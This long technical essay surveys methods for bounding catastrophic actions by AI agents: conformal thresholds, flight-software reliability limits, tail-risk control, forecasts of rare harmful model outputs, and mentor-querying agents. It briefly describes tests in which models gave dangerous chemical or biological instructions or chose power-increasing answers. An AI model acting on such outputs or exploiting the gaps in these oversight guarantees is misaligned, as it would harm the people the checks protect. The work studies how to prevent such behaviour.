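The measure also doesn't count correct answers that become wrong with help. On the diagnoses, Qwen was right 37.4% of the time alone and 36.9% with the extra clinical information. The information corrected 10.6% of Qwen's answers, so it must have turned about 11% from right to wrong. Lowering the missed-support rate there would mean asking more questions without getting more diagnoses right.

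### Checking the state of a robot

Talli, Popovski and Simeone (2026), in *Risk-Aware Online Conformal State Probing*, use nearly the same rule for software that controls a robot from a data centre. Reading the robot's sensors requires communication, so the software often acts on a prediction of where the robot is. An outage is a step at which the action chosen from the prediction would be worse than the best action by more than a set tolerance. The software can detect an outage only if it reads the sensors. It reads them when the predicted chance of an outage reaches a threshold, and at random otherwise. The rule limits the share of outages that the software misses.

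Their proof accounts for the random checks more tightly, so with the settings above and 10,000 outages, the excess is at most about 9 percentage points instead of 20. The tighter bound appears to apply to both methods because they update their thresholds in the same way.

In a simulation with 30 possible states, four actions and 100,000 steps, the method met a 30% target whether its predictions were accurate, overconfident or underconfident. Overconfident predictions made it look more often, as one would hope. A controller trained from scratch to look at about the same rate missed up to 40% of the outages, although it traded off looks against reward somewhat better.

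Talli and colleagues argue that safety-critical systems need more than an average-case guarantee. Their guarantee covers the worst case over sequences of states, so it holds in a hostile environment, but within a sequence it limits only an average over outages. The software may miss 30% of them, and the rule does not prevent the worst outage from being one of those missed.

### Learning from the harm

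All these methods correct themselves after mistakes, so they are poorly suited to irreversible ones. With a 1% target, the adaptive level needs three misses close together before its prediction set includes every possible answer. If those misses are payments to a fraudster, three payments have already gone out by then.

Random questions reduce this problem. When the agent asks, a person sees the proposed action before anyone carries it out, so a mistake can tighten the threshold without doing any damage. This kind of exploration is also safe, because the agent asks where it would otherwise have acted, and at worst it wastes a question. But with μ at 10%, nine cases below the threshold go ahead for each one that a person checks, and most of the mistakes there will happen before the threshold has moved enough to stop them.

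A larger μ catches more errors. Kiyani and colleagues tried values from 5% to 70% on one task. As μ rose, the error rate settled faster and more smoothly, but the agent asked more questions, and at the upper end it asked about most cases.

Stricter budgets don't solve this either. With a target of 0.01% and a step size of 0.005, one miss pushes the adaptive level below zero, and the program then keeps every answer for about the next 9,800 cases. But this happens only after the miss. Until then, only the starting threshold protects the office, and that threshold depends on calibration data from before the shift.

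## Flight software: how much evidence a very rare failure needs

When a mistake can't be undone, the starting threshold has to be right before the agent takes its first action. Engineers who certify aircraft have the same problem. A failure of the flight-control software can kill everyone on board, so before the first passengers fly, the engineers need evidence that such a failure will almost never happen.

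### One failure in a billion hours

The usual target for a large civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains this number by allowing one accident per 10 million hours from all of an aircraft's systems together, then dividing that allowance equally among about 100 failures that could each cause an accident. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that at the target rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years. They consider this a reasonable requirement, since each aircraft has many critical systems.

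The target is an average rate. The US regulator's guidance, FAA *AC 25.1309-1B*, defines it as the predicted number of failures over the life of all aircraft of a type, divided by their total operating hours. An aircraft type can therefore meet the target even if most of its risk falls at take-off and landing, when Littlewood and Strigini consider flight-control failures most likely.

### What failure-free testing can show

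Suppose a system fails on each use with probability p, independently of its other uses. The chance of n uses without a failure is (1 − p)^n. If that chance is below 5%, a clean test would be a surprise, so a clean test rules out that value of p with 95% confidence. The boundary is the value at which

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

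p ≈ 3/n.

This zero-failure bound gives 0.6% for 500 clean cases, the same limit as in the image classifier example. Lowering the bound to one in a billion takes three billion clean trials, or three billion failure-free hours if failures arrive at a constant rate. One system running day and night would need about 340,000 years, and a thousand systems about 340. A single failure during the test raises the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours.

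Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long a test would run before its first failure. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight, its first failure would come after 10 billion hours on average. Even with 10,000 copies tested at once, that would take 114 years.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what a tester should believe. Someone with no prior opinion who has seen a program run for t hours without failing should give it an even chance of running for another t hours. To give it an even chance of running for a billion hours, the tester must first see it run for a billion. Prior beliefs could reduce the testing required, but only if they were very strong. In one of their examples, the requirement is a median time to failure of a million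 hours and the test lasts 1,000 hours, so the tester must already believe in the million-hour median before the test starts.

Testing has become faster since then. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini note that cheap computers can simulate very long tests. The remaining doubt is whether the simulator is accurate and whether the program that judges each output is right. They also say that the numerical limit depends on the system and on how much testing its owner can pay for, and reject the single limit for all software that some readers had attributed to them. A developer could similarly run an office agent through millions of simulated actions, but something would have to judge correctly which of them were catastrophic.

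### Debugging and backup versions

One way engineers have tried to reach the target with less testing is to remove faults and extrapolate the improvement. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli analyse, a program failed on 98% of inputs after one bug was removed and on 0.08% after six were. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the failure rate and extended it to the rate that flight control requires. The line reached that rate after 23 bugs, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of testing. Debugging slows down because testing first finds the faults that cause the most failures. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

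Another way is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let the versions vote. The vote goes wrong only if at least two versions fail on the same input. If each fails once in a million inputs, independently of the others, the vote fails about three times in a trillion. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because some inputs are hard for every programmer.

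Butler and Finelli show that engineers can't confirm independence with a practical amount of testing either. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. Independent versions would then fail together about once in 10 billion hours, but suppose the true rate is once in 10 million hours. A 100-year test would probably produce no joint failure, and the engineers might conclude that the versions were independent. The same problem arises when a second AI model checks the first one's actions.

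The certification standard for aircraft software at the time stated no failure rate and relied on good development practice. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten, someone with no other information should still give the next product a one-in-twelve chance of falling short.

### Catastrophes that the calibration set misses

Suppose one in 10,000 of the office agent's accepted actions is a catastrophe, such as a transfer that empties the company's account. The agent's owner calibrates the threshold on 1,000 accepted actions. The chance that none of them is a catastrophe is 0.9999^1,000, or about 90%. The owner finds perhaps six ordinary errors, so the agent appears to be within its 1% error budget. It is, since its total error rate is about 0.6%, but it will still cause about 100 catastrophes in a million accepted actions.

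| Catastrophes among accepted actions | Expected number in a million | Chance that 1,000 actions contain none | Clean actions needed to rule out this rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 37% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 90% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 99% | 300,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 | 99.9% | 3 million |

The last column uses the zero-failure bound at 95% confidence. For the owner's 1,000 actions, the bound is 0.3%, which would allow up to 3,000 catastrophes per million actions.

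A separate limit for catastrophes doesn't solve this, because the calibration set contains none, so the owner can't tell whether the agent's uncertainty score would be high or low for one. The separate limit for dangerous fields in tool calls didn't have this problem, because its calibration set contained attacks.

### Counting a catastrophe as 10,000 errors

An owner might try to fix this by giving catastrophes more weight. Let an ordinary error cost 1 and a catastrophe 10,000, and let the budget be an average loss of 0.01 per action, the equivalent of 1% ordinary errors. In the conformal risk control formula, the largest possible loss is now 10,000, so a threshold passes if

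(total calibration loss + 10,000) / (n + 1) ≤ 0.01.

Even if the calibration set contains no errors, n has to be at least 999,999. If 0.5% of the actions are ordinary errors, they use half the budget, and n has to be about two million. With only 1,000 cases, the left-hand side is at least 9.99, almost a thousand times the budget, so the agent has to ask about every action.

If the owner mistakenly added 1 instead of 10,000, the threshold from the example above would satisfy the formula. The true average loss would then be about 1 per action, a hundred times the budget. Almost all of that loss would come from catastrophes that did not appear in the calibration set.

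The weights don't reduce the data requirement, because they restate the same limit. A budget of 0.01 with a weight of 10,000 allows one catastrophe in a million actions, and certifying that rate takes about a million cases even without weights. The requirement falls only if the worst loss really is smaller. If the bank limits the agent's transfers so that the worst one costs as much as 100 ordinary errors, 10,000 cases can be enough.

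Chow's cost rule doesn't require a set number of calibration examples, but it would defer whenever the chance of such a catastrophe exceeded about one in 10,000. Checking that a score is accurate at that level takes tens of thousands of labelled actions with similar scores.

### Limits on the worst losses

Some methods limit the worst part of the loss distribution instead of the average loss. The value at risk (VaR) at 99% is the loss that 99% of cases do not exceed. The conditional value at risk (CVaR) at 99% is the average loss in the worst 1% of cases.

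*Quantile Risk Control* (Snell, Zollo and colleagues, 2022) bounds both VaR and CVaR by sorting the calibration losses. The method uses each loss's position in the order to calculate a minimum for the share of all cases with a loss no larger than that one. Together these minimums give an upper limit on every quantile, and therefore on both measures, with a chosen confidence. The losses have to be independent draws from the same distribution.

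A simple version of the calculation uses only the largest calibration loss. For that loss to be a 95% upper limit on a quantile, there must be at least 299 cases for the 99% quantile, 2,995 for the 99.9% quantile and 29,956 for the 99.99% quantile. These minimums come from the same formula as the zero-failure bound. If one case in 10,000 is a catastrophe, the 99.9% quantile is an ordinary loss, and a limit on it holds however bad the catastrophes are.

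CVaR does account for the size of catastrophic losses, but the method requires the largest possible loss as an input, because it has to assume that unseen cases could be that bad. After 1,000 clean cases, catastrophes could still make up 0.3% of all actions, or nearly a third of the worst 1%. If a catastrophe causes a loss of 10,000, the upper limit on the 99% CVaR is at least about 3,000, while the true value in the example is about 100. If the owner wrongly entered 100 as the largest possible loss, the upper limit could be as low as 31, well below the true value.

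*Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* (2026) argues that the earlier bounds often overestimate risk. A sharper calculation can help when the sample contains some large losses. But when a sample of 1,000 contains no catastrophes, no method that is right 95% of the time for every possible distribution can give a bound much below 3,000, because a catastrophe rate just under 0.3% would produce such a sample more than 5% of the time.

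*Conformal Risk Training* (2025) extends conformal risk control from the average loss to CVaR, for losses that are exchangeable and monotone. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) also addresses tail control, for language models. Controlling CVaR instead of the average loss hardly changes the amount of data needed. An average loss of 1 in the worst 1% of cases contributes 0.01 to the overall average, so limiting the 99% CVaR to 1 again takes about a million cases when a catastrophe has a loss of 10,000.

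*Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (2026) does not assume a stable source and adjusts the setting as losses arrive. It describes tail control as inherently difficult because the events that define the tail are observed least often. Its method also has the same weakness as the other self-correcting thresholds when harm is irreversible.

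### Extrapolating from near misses

A calibration case usually gives one yes-or-no answer, but a language model's output varies from run to run. A developer can repeat a query many times to estimate its probability of producing a harmful answer, even if most runs are harmless. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, calls this the elicitation probability. It uses the highest probabilities in a small sample of queries to forecast the highest in a much larger one.

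They convert each elicitation probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and assume that in the tail, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls linearly with that score. They fit the line to the ten highest scores. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in large samples. If it holds, −log p for the highest-scoring query shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

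Suppose, with invented numbers, that the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of one in a thousand. The logarithm of the probability has halved, which means the probability has become its square root. Repeating that step for each further tenfold increase in queries gives a forecast of about 3% for the riskiest in 10,000 and about 18% for the riskiest in 100,000.

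Jones and colleagues tested their forecasting method on four Anthropic models with queries that sought instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. Some forecasts were very far off, so the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and was too low 72% of the time.

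They also tested a model with system prompts for various jobs and multiple-choice questions that each had one misaligned answer, such as a choice that increased the model's own power. When no prompt in the small sample led to the misaligned answer, their forecasts of how often it would appear in the larger sample were off by about a factor of ten on average.

An agent's developer could estimate how often each calibration situation leads to a catastrophic action that passes the threshold, then extrapolate. This could reveal a danger that 1,000 clean runs would miss. But the forecasts don't come with uncertainty estimates, so the developer wouldn't know how much margin to add. The experiments also cover at most a thousandfold increase in scale, and the forecasts assume that future queries come from the same source as the sample. Jones and colleagues didn't test a change of source, and they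 note that attackers may adapt.

The straight line also assumes that the worst cases are more extreme versions of those in the sample. Littlewood and Strigini warn that this kind of assumption is often wrong for software, because specific combinations of events trigger its failures. If one situation in 50,000 triggers a separate fault, the ten riskiest of 1,000 situations may give no sign of it.

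### Estimating how much the sample has missed

Good–Turing estimation gives the probability that the next case will be of a kind that has not appeared before. If a kind of case has probability p, the chance that it is missing from n cases and then turns up next is p(1 − p)^n. The chance that it appears exactly once in n cases is np(1 − p)^(n−1). Dividing the second expression by n gives almost the first. Adding over all kinds, the probability that the next case is new is therefore approximately

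f₁/n,

where f₁ is the number of kinds that appeared exactly once. If 40 kinds of action appear once among the office agent's 1,000 calibration actions, about 4% of its future actions will be of kinds that the set lacks. In a million actions, that is 40,000.

*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) extends this idea to kinds with too few examples, such as fewer than five. How much probability falls in such kinds depends heavily on what counts as a kind. Classifying 1,533 recordings from motion sensors worn by two people by activity alone gave 14 kinds. Adding the sensor's tilt and how vigorous the movement was gave 78, and more of the data fell into kinds with few examples. With a still finer division, about 95% of the probability was in kinds with fewer than five examples.

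Their 95%, however, leaves out the kinds that never appeared, because they used each kind's frequency in the sample as its probability, which is zero for an unseen kind. The Good–Turing formula would estimate the total probability of the unseen kinds, provided the cases are drawn independently from the same source as those the agent will meet in use.

The estimate measures novelty rather than danger. Pal and colleagues propose weighting each kind by the harm it could do, but someone would have to supply weights for kinds nobody has seen. A catastrophe can also belong to a familiar kind. If the owner counts all bank transfers as one kind, hundreds of harmless transfers make a catastrophic one look well covered.

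### Always asking before irreversible actions

An owner can avoid estimating the chance of catastrophe by having the agent ask before every action on a fixed list, whatever the action's score. The list might include payments, permanent deletions and messages to people outside the company. Similarly, under the FAA's fail-safe principle, designers must assume that any single component will fail during a flight, however unlikely that is, and ensure that the failure isn't catastrophic. The numerical targets supplement this principle. Littlewood and Strigini likewise suggest arranging a system's surroundings so that its software doesn't need to be ultra-reliable. Under the British nuclear guidance they cite, safety-critical software is never assumed to have a failure probability below one in 10,000, so separate safety mechanisms are used as well.

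An always-ask rule works even if the calibration set contains no catastrophes. Instead of relying on that data, it assumes that the list contains every action that could be catastrophic and that the person will stop the bad ones. Suppose the agent proposes 100 catastrophes in a million actions, the list covers 95 of them, and the person stops 99% of those. About six catastrophes get through, five of them because they were not on the list. Showing that unlisted catastrophes are rarer than one in a million would again take three million actions without one.

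The person's reliability is easier to test. The owner can plant fake catastrophic requests among the real ones, and if the person stops all of 300, the zero-failure bound puts the miss rate below 1%. If the person is no more likely to miss the agent's real catastrophes than the planted ones, the owner can multiply the two rates. With an agent that proposes a catastrophe at most once in 10,000 actions and a person who misses at most one in 100, at most one action in a million would be a catastrophe that gets through, and showing this would take about 30,300 cases.

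The multiplication is valid only if the person is as likely to stop a real catastrophe as a planted one. Knight and Leveson's programs failed together on hard inputs, and a forged invoice good enough to fool the agent may well fool the person too. If the person missed half of the agent's real catastrophes, 50 per million actions would get through. A person who has approved thousands of harmless requests may also stop reading them closely. Measuring the miss rate on the agent's own catastrophic proposals would take 300 of them with no misses, and an agent that makes one such proposal per 10,000 actions would need about three million actions to produce 300.

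## An agent that can query a mentor: avoiding catastrophe over a whole lifetime

A list of actions that always need approval covers only the dangers its author thought of. Several theorists have studied agents that start with no such list and no calibration data, but can ask a trusted mentor for help at any time. The theorists' guarantees cover the agent's whole lifetime, including its first action.

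In these models, when the agent asks, the mentor chooses the action rather than approving or rejecting the agent's proposal. Cohen and Hutter (2020) argue in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* that this is preferable because a person may fail to notice that someone else's series of actions leads to disaster, even if they would never act that way themselves.

### Multiplying the chances of survival

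*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) defines a catastrophe as any irreparable harm. In each of T rounds, the agent sees an input, then either acts or asks the mentor. An action's payoff is the probability that it causes no catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened before. The product of the payoffs is the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe in all T rounds. This holds even if the rounds depend on each other, because each payoff is already conditional on there being no earlier catastrophe.

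Two agents with the same average payoff can have very different products. Suppose one agent makes 10,000 payments with a 0.01% risk of catastrophe in each. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe in all of them is 37%. Another agent runs no risk in the first 9,999 payments but is certain to cause a catastrophe in the last, so its chance is zero. Both have an average payoff of 99.99%.

Plaut and colleagues define the agent's regret as the mentor's chance of surviving all T rounds minus the agent's. They want both the regret and the share of rounds in which the agent queries the mentor to approach zero as T grows. An average risk per round that approaches zero would not be enough. If the risk per round were 1/√T, an agent with a million rounds would have a 0.1% risk in each, and would almost certainly not survive them all.

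The agent never sees the payoffs, since people can observe whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's choices, so it needs a way to apply them to new inputs. The paper assumes "local generalization", meaning that copying what the mentor did for a similar input is nearly as good as asking again. If the two inputs are a distance r apart, copying lowers the payoff by at most L × r, where L is a constant.

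### Why asking rarely can lead to catastrophe

The paper proves that this assumption isn't enough. For any algorithm that queries the mentor in a share of rounds approaching zero, the worst-case regret approaches 1, so there are environments where the mentor never causes a catastrophe but the agent almost certainly does.

The proof builds such an environment. Here is a version with a million rounds, 10,000 questions and L equal to 1:

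1. Each input is a random number between 0 and 1. The environment divides this range into 20,000 equal sections and tosses a coin for each section to decide which of two actions is right there.
2. The right action has a payoff of 1. The wrong action also has a payoff of 1 at the edges of the section, but its payoff falls steadily to 1 − 1/40,000 in the middle. On average, a wrong action carries a risk of 1/80,000.
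3. An answer from the mentor reveals the right action in one section and nothing about the others. With 10,000 questions, the agent has to guess in at least half of the sections, and it guesses wrong in about half of those.
4. That makes about 250,000 wrong actions. Their risks add up to 3.1, so the agent's chance of survival is about e^−3.1, or 4%. The mentor's is 100%.

This is an average over the coin tosses, so at least one set of results is that bad or worse. With 1,000 questions and 2,000 sections, the chance of survival falls to about 3 in 100 trillion. With 100,000 questions and 200,000 sections, the chance is 73%, so the theorem applies to agents that ask ever more rarely and doesn't imply catastrophe for one that keeps asking on a tenth of its rounds.

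The proof uses a number of sections between the number of questions and the number of rounds, to avoid two extremes. If there were only 10,000 sections, the agent could ask once in each. If there were a million, each wrong action would be so close to harmless that the agent would have about a 78% chance of surviving even if it were wrong every time.

### When the agent can learn what the mentor would do

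In the construction, the mentor could be following any of 2^20,000 possible policies, and nothing learned in one section helps in another. The positive theorem assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. There are two versions of this condition:

- The class has a finite Littlestone dimension. This means that a learner who found out the right answer after every round would make only a limited number of mistakes, even if an opponent chose the inputs.
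- The class has a finite VC dimension, the measure of complexity used earlier for groups of patients, and the inputs are "smooth". Smooth inputs can change from round to round, but no narrow range of them can be too likely.

A rule like "pay any invoice below a certain amount" meets only the second condition. An opponent who picks the inputs can keep choosing amounts close to the cut-off, but smooth inputs rarely fall there.

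The agent gives each candidate policy a weight. On a random share p of rounds, it asks the mentor and lowers the weight of every policy that would have chosen differently. On other rounds, it draws a policy at random according to the weights and considers the action that policy recommends. It then finds the nearest earlier input for which the mentor chose that action, counting only inputs it asked about because they were unfamiliar. If the distance to that input exceeds a set limit, the agent asks the mentor. Otherwise it takes the action. The distance is the agent's uncertainty score, and the limit is its deference threshold.

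The random questions limit how often the agent is wrong, and the distance threshold limits the loss from each wrong action. If the mentor's policy is one of N candidates, the expected number of wrong actions is at most 2 ln(N)/p². The loss from each is at most L times the threshold. The table applies these limits with 1,000 candidate policies, L equal to 1 and inputs between 0 and 1, using the paper's settings for p and the threshold.

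| Rounds | Asks if the nearest match is farther than | Random questions | Expected wrong actions, at most | Added chance of catastrophe, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.0001 | 10% of rounds | 1,382 | 14% |
| 1 billion | 0.000001 | 3.2% of rounds | 13,816 | 1.4% |
| 1 trillion | 0.00000001 | 1% of rounds | 138,155 | 0.14% |

The number of wrong actions rises with the length of the run, but each one becomes less dangerous. The distance rule makes the agent ask the mentor more questions, but their share of the rounds also falls as the run gets longer. The designer has to choose the settings for a planned number of rounds, and a longer run needs a stricter threshold from the start. The algorithm doesn't need to know L or the payoffs, so the guarantee holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization.

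For general classes, with inputs described by n features, the theorem bounds regret by T^(−1/(2n+1)) log T, up to constants. It bounds the share of rounds in which the agent asks a question by T^(−1/(4n+2)), up to constants and a logarithmic factor. These bounds shrink very slowly when there are many features. With ten features, T^(−1/(4n+2)) falls to one tenth only after 10^42 rounds.

### Mistakes that change what comes next

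The 2024 model compares the agent with the mentor on the same inputs. If an agent's mistake leaves it in a much worse situation, the model compares it only with how well the mentor would have done from there. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with an agent that must choose between two unknown doors, one leading to high reward forever ("Heaven") and the other to low reward forever ("Hell"). Every action in Hell is equally bad, so a comparison that starts there shows no difference between the agent and the mentor.

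The 2025 paper compares the total rewards of the mentor and the agent when each runs separately from the same starting state. The environment never resets, and some states may be impossible to leave, so an agent that goes to Hell when the mentor goes to Heaven loses reward at every later step.

By the theorem, the agent's total shortfall and number of questions both grow no faster than about T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). This is slower than T, so the average shortfall per step and the share of steps with a question both approach zero. The theorem assumes the same kind of learnable policy class and a version of local generalization for how the environment responds to actions. The agent asks when the nearest match is farther than T^(−1/(n+1)).

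Most of the proof shows that an algorithm with a small total risk of catastrophe also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor. For example, if the agent has a 1% chance of ever leaving the mentor's course, it loses at most about 1% of the total reward.

A guarantee on total reward gives little protection against disasters near the end of a run, because ruin in the last 1% of steps loses at most 1% of the reward. The same algorithm also has a guarantee that limits the total risk of catastrophe, including late in the run.

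Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It needs an exact measure of how similar two situations are, which amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, and nobody has one. It also has to build a large set of candidate policies, which takes a lot of computation.

### The pessimistic agent and its parameter β

Cohen and Hutter's agent has a large collection of world-models, which are possible descriptions of how the world responds to its actions, and it uses Bayes' theorem to update the probability of each one. It selects the most probable model and adds others in decreasing order of probability until the combined probability of the selected models exceeds β, a parameter between 0 and 1. It then chooses the plan whose lowest expected reward across these models is highest.

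Suppose five models have probabilities of 60%, 25%, 9%, 4% and 2%, and only the last one predicts that a payment will ruin the company. With β at 0.95, the agent stops after four models and ignores that prediction. With β at 0.99, it has to include the fifth.

The agent asks the mentor when even its best plan could earn nothing under some model in the set. It also draws one world-model and one guess about the mentor's behaviour at random from its beliefs, uses them to estimate what the mentor would earn, and asks when that estimate exceeds its worst-case estimate of its own earnings by more than a random margin. The probability of asking approaches zero over time, though the paper gives no rate.

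The safety theorem concerns an event E that has never happened before, such as emptying the company's account. With probability at least

1 − (1 − β)/w_E,

the agent never causes E for the first time at any point in its life. Either E never happens, or it first happens through an action the mentor chose. Here w_E is the probability the agent gave at the start to a particular model, in which the world works exactly as it really does until E happens and all rewards are zero from then on. (Cohen and Hutter write w_E as a product of two terms.)

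The proof has three steps:

1. Until E happens, this gloomy model and the true one make identical predictions, so no evidence can change the ratio of their probabilities.
2. The true model's probability can fall through bad luck, but the chance that it ever falls to 1/c of its starting value is at most 1/c. The same therefore holds for the gloomy model as long as E hasn't happened.
3. While the gloomy model's probability is above 1 − β, the agent has to include it. Any plan that causes E immediately then has a worst-case reward of zero, so the agent picks another plan or asks.

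Unlike with an always-ask list, the designer doesn't have to describe E, or even think of it. But w_E might be tiny. If it is one in a million, limiting the chance of failure to 1% requires β to be 0.99999999. A designer who can't describe E can't calculate w_E, and so can't tell whether a given β is high enough. The agent's collection must also contain the true world-model and models that can recognise E.

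The theorem doesn't cover events that have happened before, such as paying a forged invoice when the mentor has already paid one. It also doesn't stop the agent from making rare events common. Cohen and Hutter give the example of a mentor who chooses between heads and tails by tossing a fair coin, when heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives 1/2. Whatever β is, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time. In the same way, it could come to take a risky shortcut often when the mentor takes it only once a year.

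Other work uses similar reasoning about the true model's probability. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, a 2024 paper, derives a limit on the chance of harm from each action. With probability at least 1 − δ, at every step, the true chance of harm is at most the largest value, over all theories i, of

(probability of i now) × (chance of harm according to i) / (δ × starting probability of the true theory).

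Suppose δ is 5%, the true theory started with a probability of 1%, and only one theory predicts harm, with probability 100%. If that theory now has a probability of one in a million, the limit is 0.2%, and a guard with a 1% threshold would allow the action. If it has a probability of one in 10,000, the limit is 20%, and the guard would ask. Unlike a conformal guarantee, the limit applies to each action rather than to an average over actions, but someone has to know the true theory's starting probability.

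*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes a Bayesian agent that hands control to a trusted mentor when, given its uncertainty, pursuing reward seems risky. The paper proves that the agent's average shortfall against its best mentor approaches zero, and that the agent's own reward-seeking policy doesn't trigger any given simple event before a mentor has. It leaves computable approximations to future work.

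### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, address rare events directly. Their agent seeks no reward and only tries to imitate a human demonstrator. It has a collection of models of the demonstrator and updates their probabilities whenever the demonstrator acts. The agent uses the parameter α to decide which models to keep, not as a risk budget. It keeps a model if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that model and all the more probable ones.

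The agent takes each action with the lowest probability that any of the kept models assigns to it, and asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability. In this invented example, the demonstrator either pays an invoice or holds it.

| | Probability of the model | Pay | Hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| Model B | 9% | 60% | 40% |
| Model C | 1% | 0% | 100% |

With α at 0.05, the agent keeps A and B. It pays with probability 60%, holds with probability 10% and asks with probability 30%. With α at 0.005, it also keeps C, so it never pays without asking, and it asks with probability 90%.

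Let w be the probability the agent initially assigned to the true demonstrator model. The true model stays among the kept models forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. While it does, the agent never takes an action on its own with a higher probability than the demonstrator would. If the agent asks with probability θ, the total probability of any action, including those the demonstrator chooses when asked, is therefore at most 1 + θ times its probability with the demonstrator alone. At a 1% chance of asking in each of 100 steps, an event can become at most 1.01^100, or about 2.7, times as likely.

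The chance of asking may be much higher early on, so the theorem uses a limit on all the questions together. The expected sum of θ³ over the agent's whole life is at most

s = A α^−3 (24/w + 12),

where A is the number of possible actions. Now take a bad event that the demonstrator would cause within t steps with probability P. The probability that the imitator causes it while the true model is among the kept ones is at most

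t²s / [log(t²s / (27P)) − 3 log log(1 + t^(2/3) s^(1/3) / (3P^(1/3)))]³.

The imitator's total probability of causing the event can exceed this by at most α/w. The formula approaches zero as P does, but extremely slowly. With two equally likely models, two actions, 100 steps and α at 0.005, it gives a value below 1 only if P is less than about e^−21,000. It therefore gives no useful limit for an event that the demonstrator has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing. The guarantee is much stronger for events the demonstrator would never cause. The formula is then zero, so the imitator's chance of causing them is at most α/w, or 1% in this example.

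The imitator did far better in a simulation than these limits suggest. The demonstrator was a travel agent who recommended restaurants to three clients, choosing four features at random in proportions that suited each client. A client quit once the recommendations clearly didn't fit those proportions. The imitator considered about half a million possible models, with α set to 10^−14. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked the demonstrator an average of 487 times per run, and no client quit.

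Cohen and colleagues say the main weaknesses are the need for a collection that contains the true demonstrator and the choice of α. They suggest setting α a few orders of magnitude below w, but have no general method for estimating w. The event guarantee also requires the world to respond to an action the same way whoever takes it. A fraudster who can tell when the agent is working alone would break this condition.

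### Assumptions in place of calibration data

None of these guarantees needs exchangeable data. In the Littlestone-dimension version of Plaut and colleagues' theorem, an opponent may even choose each input after seeing everything the agent has done. The agent also doesn't need examples of catastrophes, which flight software and the office agent lacked, because it learns from the mentor's actions.

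A safe mentor takes the place of those examples. Regret measures only the risk the agent adds to the mentor's own, so if the mentor has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe over the whole run, the agent's chance may be slightly higher. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid applications for which no nearly safe mentor exists. Like KnowNo, the theorems don't account for a mentor who becomes careless as the questions become routine.

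Local generalization may also fail when the stakes are highest. A forged invoice can differ from a real one by a single digit in the account number. If the distance between the two is 0.001 and paying the forged one is certain to be a catastrophe, L has to be at least 1,000. Every figure in the last column of the table would then be 1,000 times larger, and even the limit for a trillion rounds would exceed 100%. A better distance measure would place the two invoices far apart, but to build one, the designer would have to know that the account number matters.

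The Bayesian agents avoid this problem by considering an enormous range of possible worlds. Computing their beliefs exactly is infeasible unless the collection of models is very simple, and the guarantee doesn't necessarily hold for an approximation.

An office can check a calibrated threshold by auditing a few thousand decisions, but it has no comparable test for whether its collection of models contains the true one, or whether L is 1 or 1,000. A long run without accidents wouldn't confirm these assumptions, because an agent can go a long time without meeting an input on which they fail.
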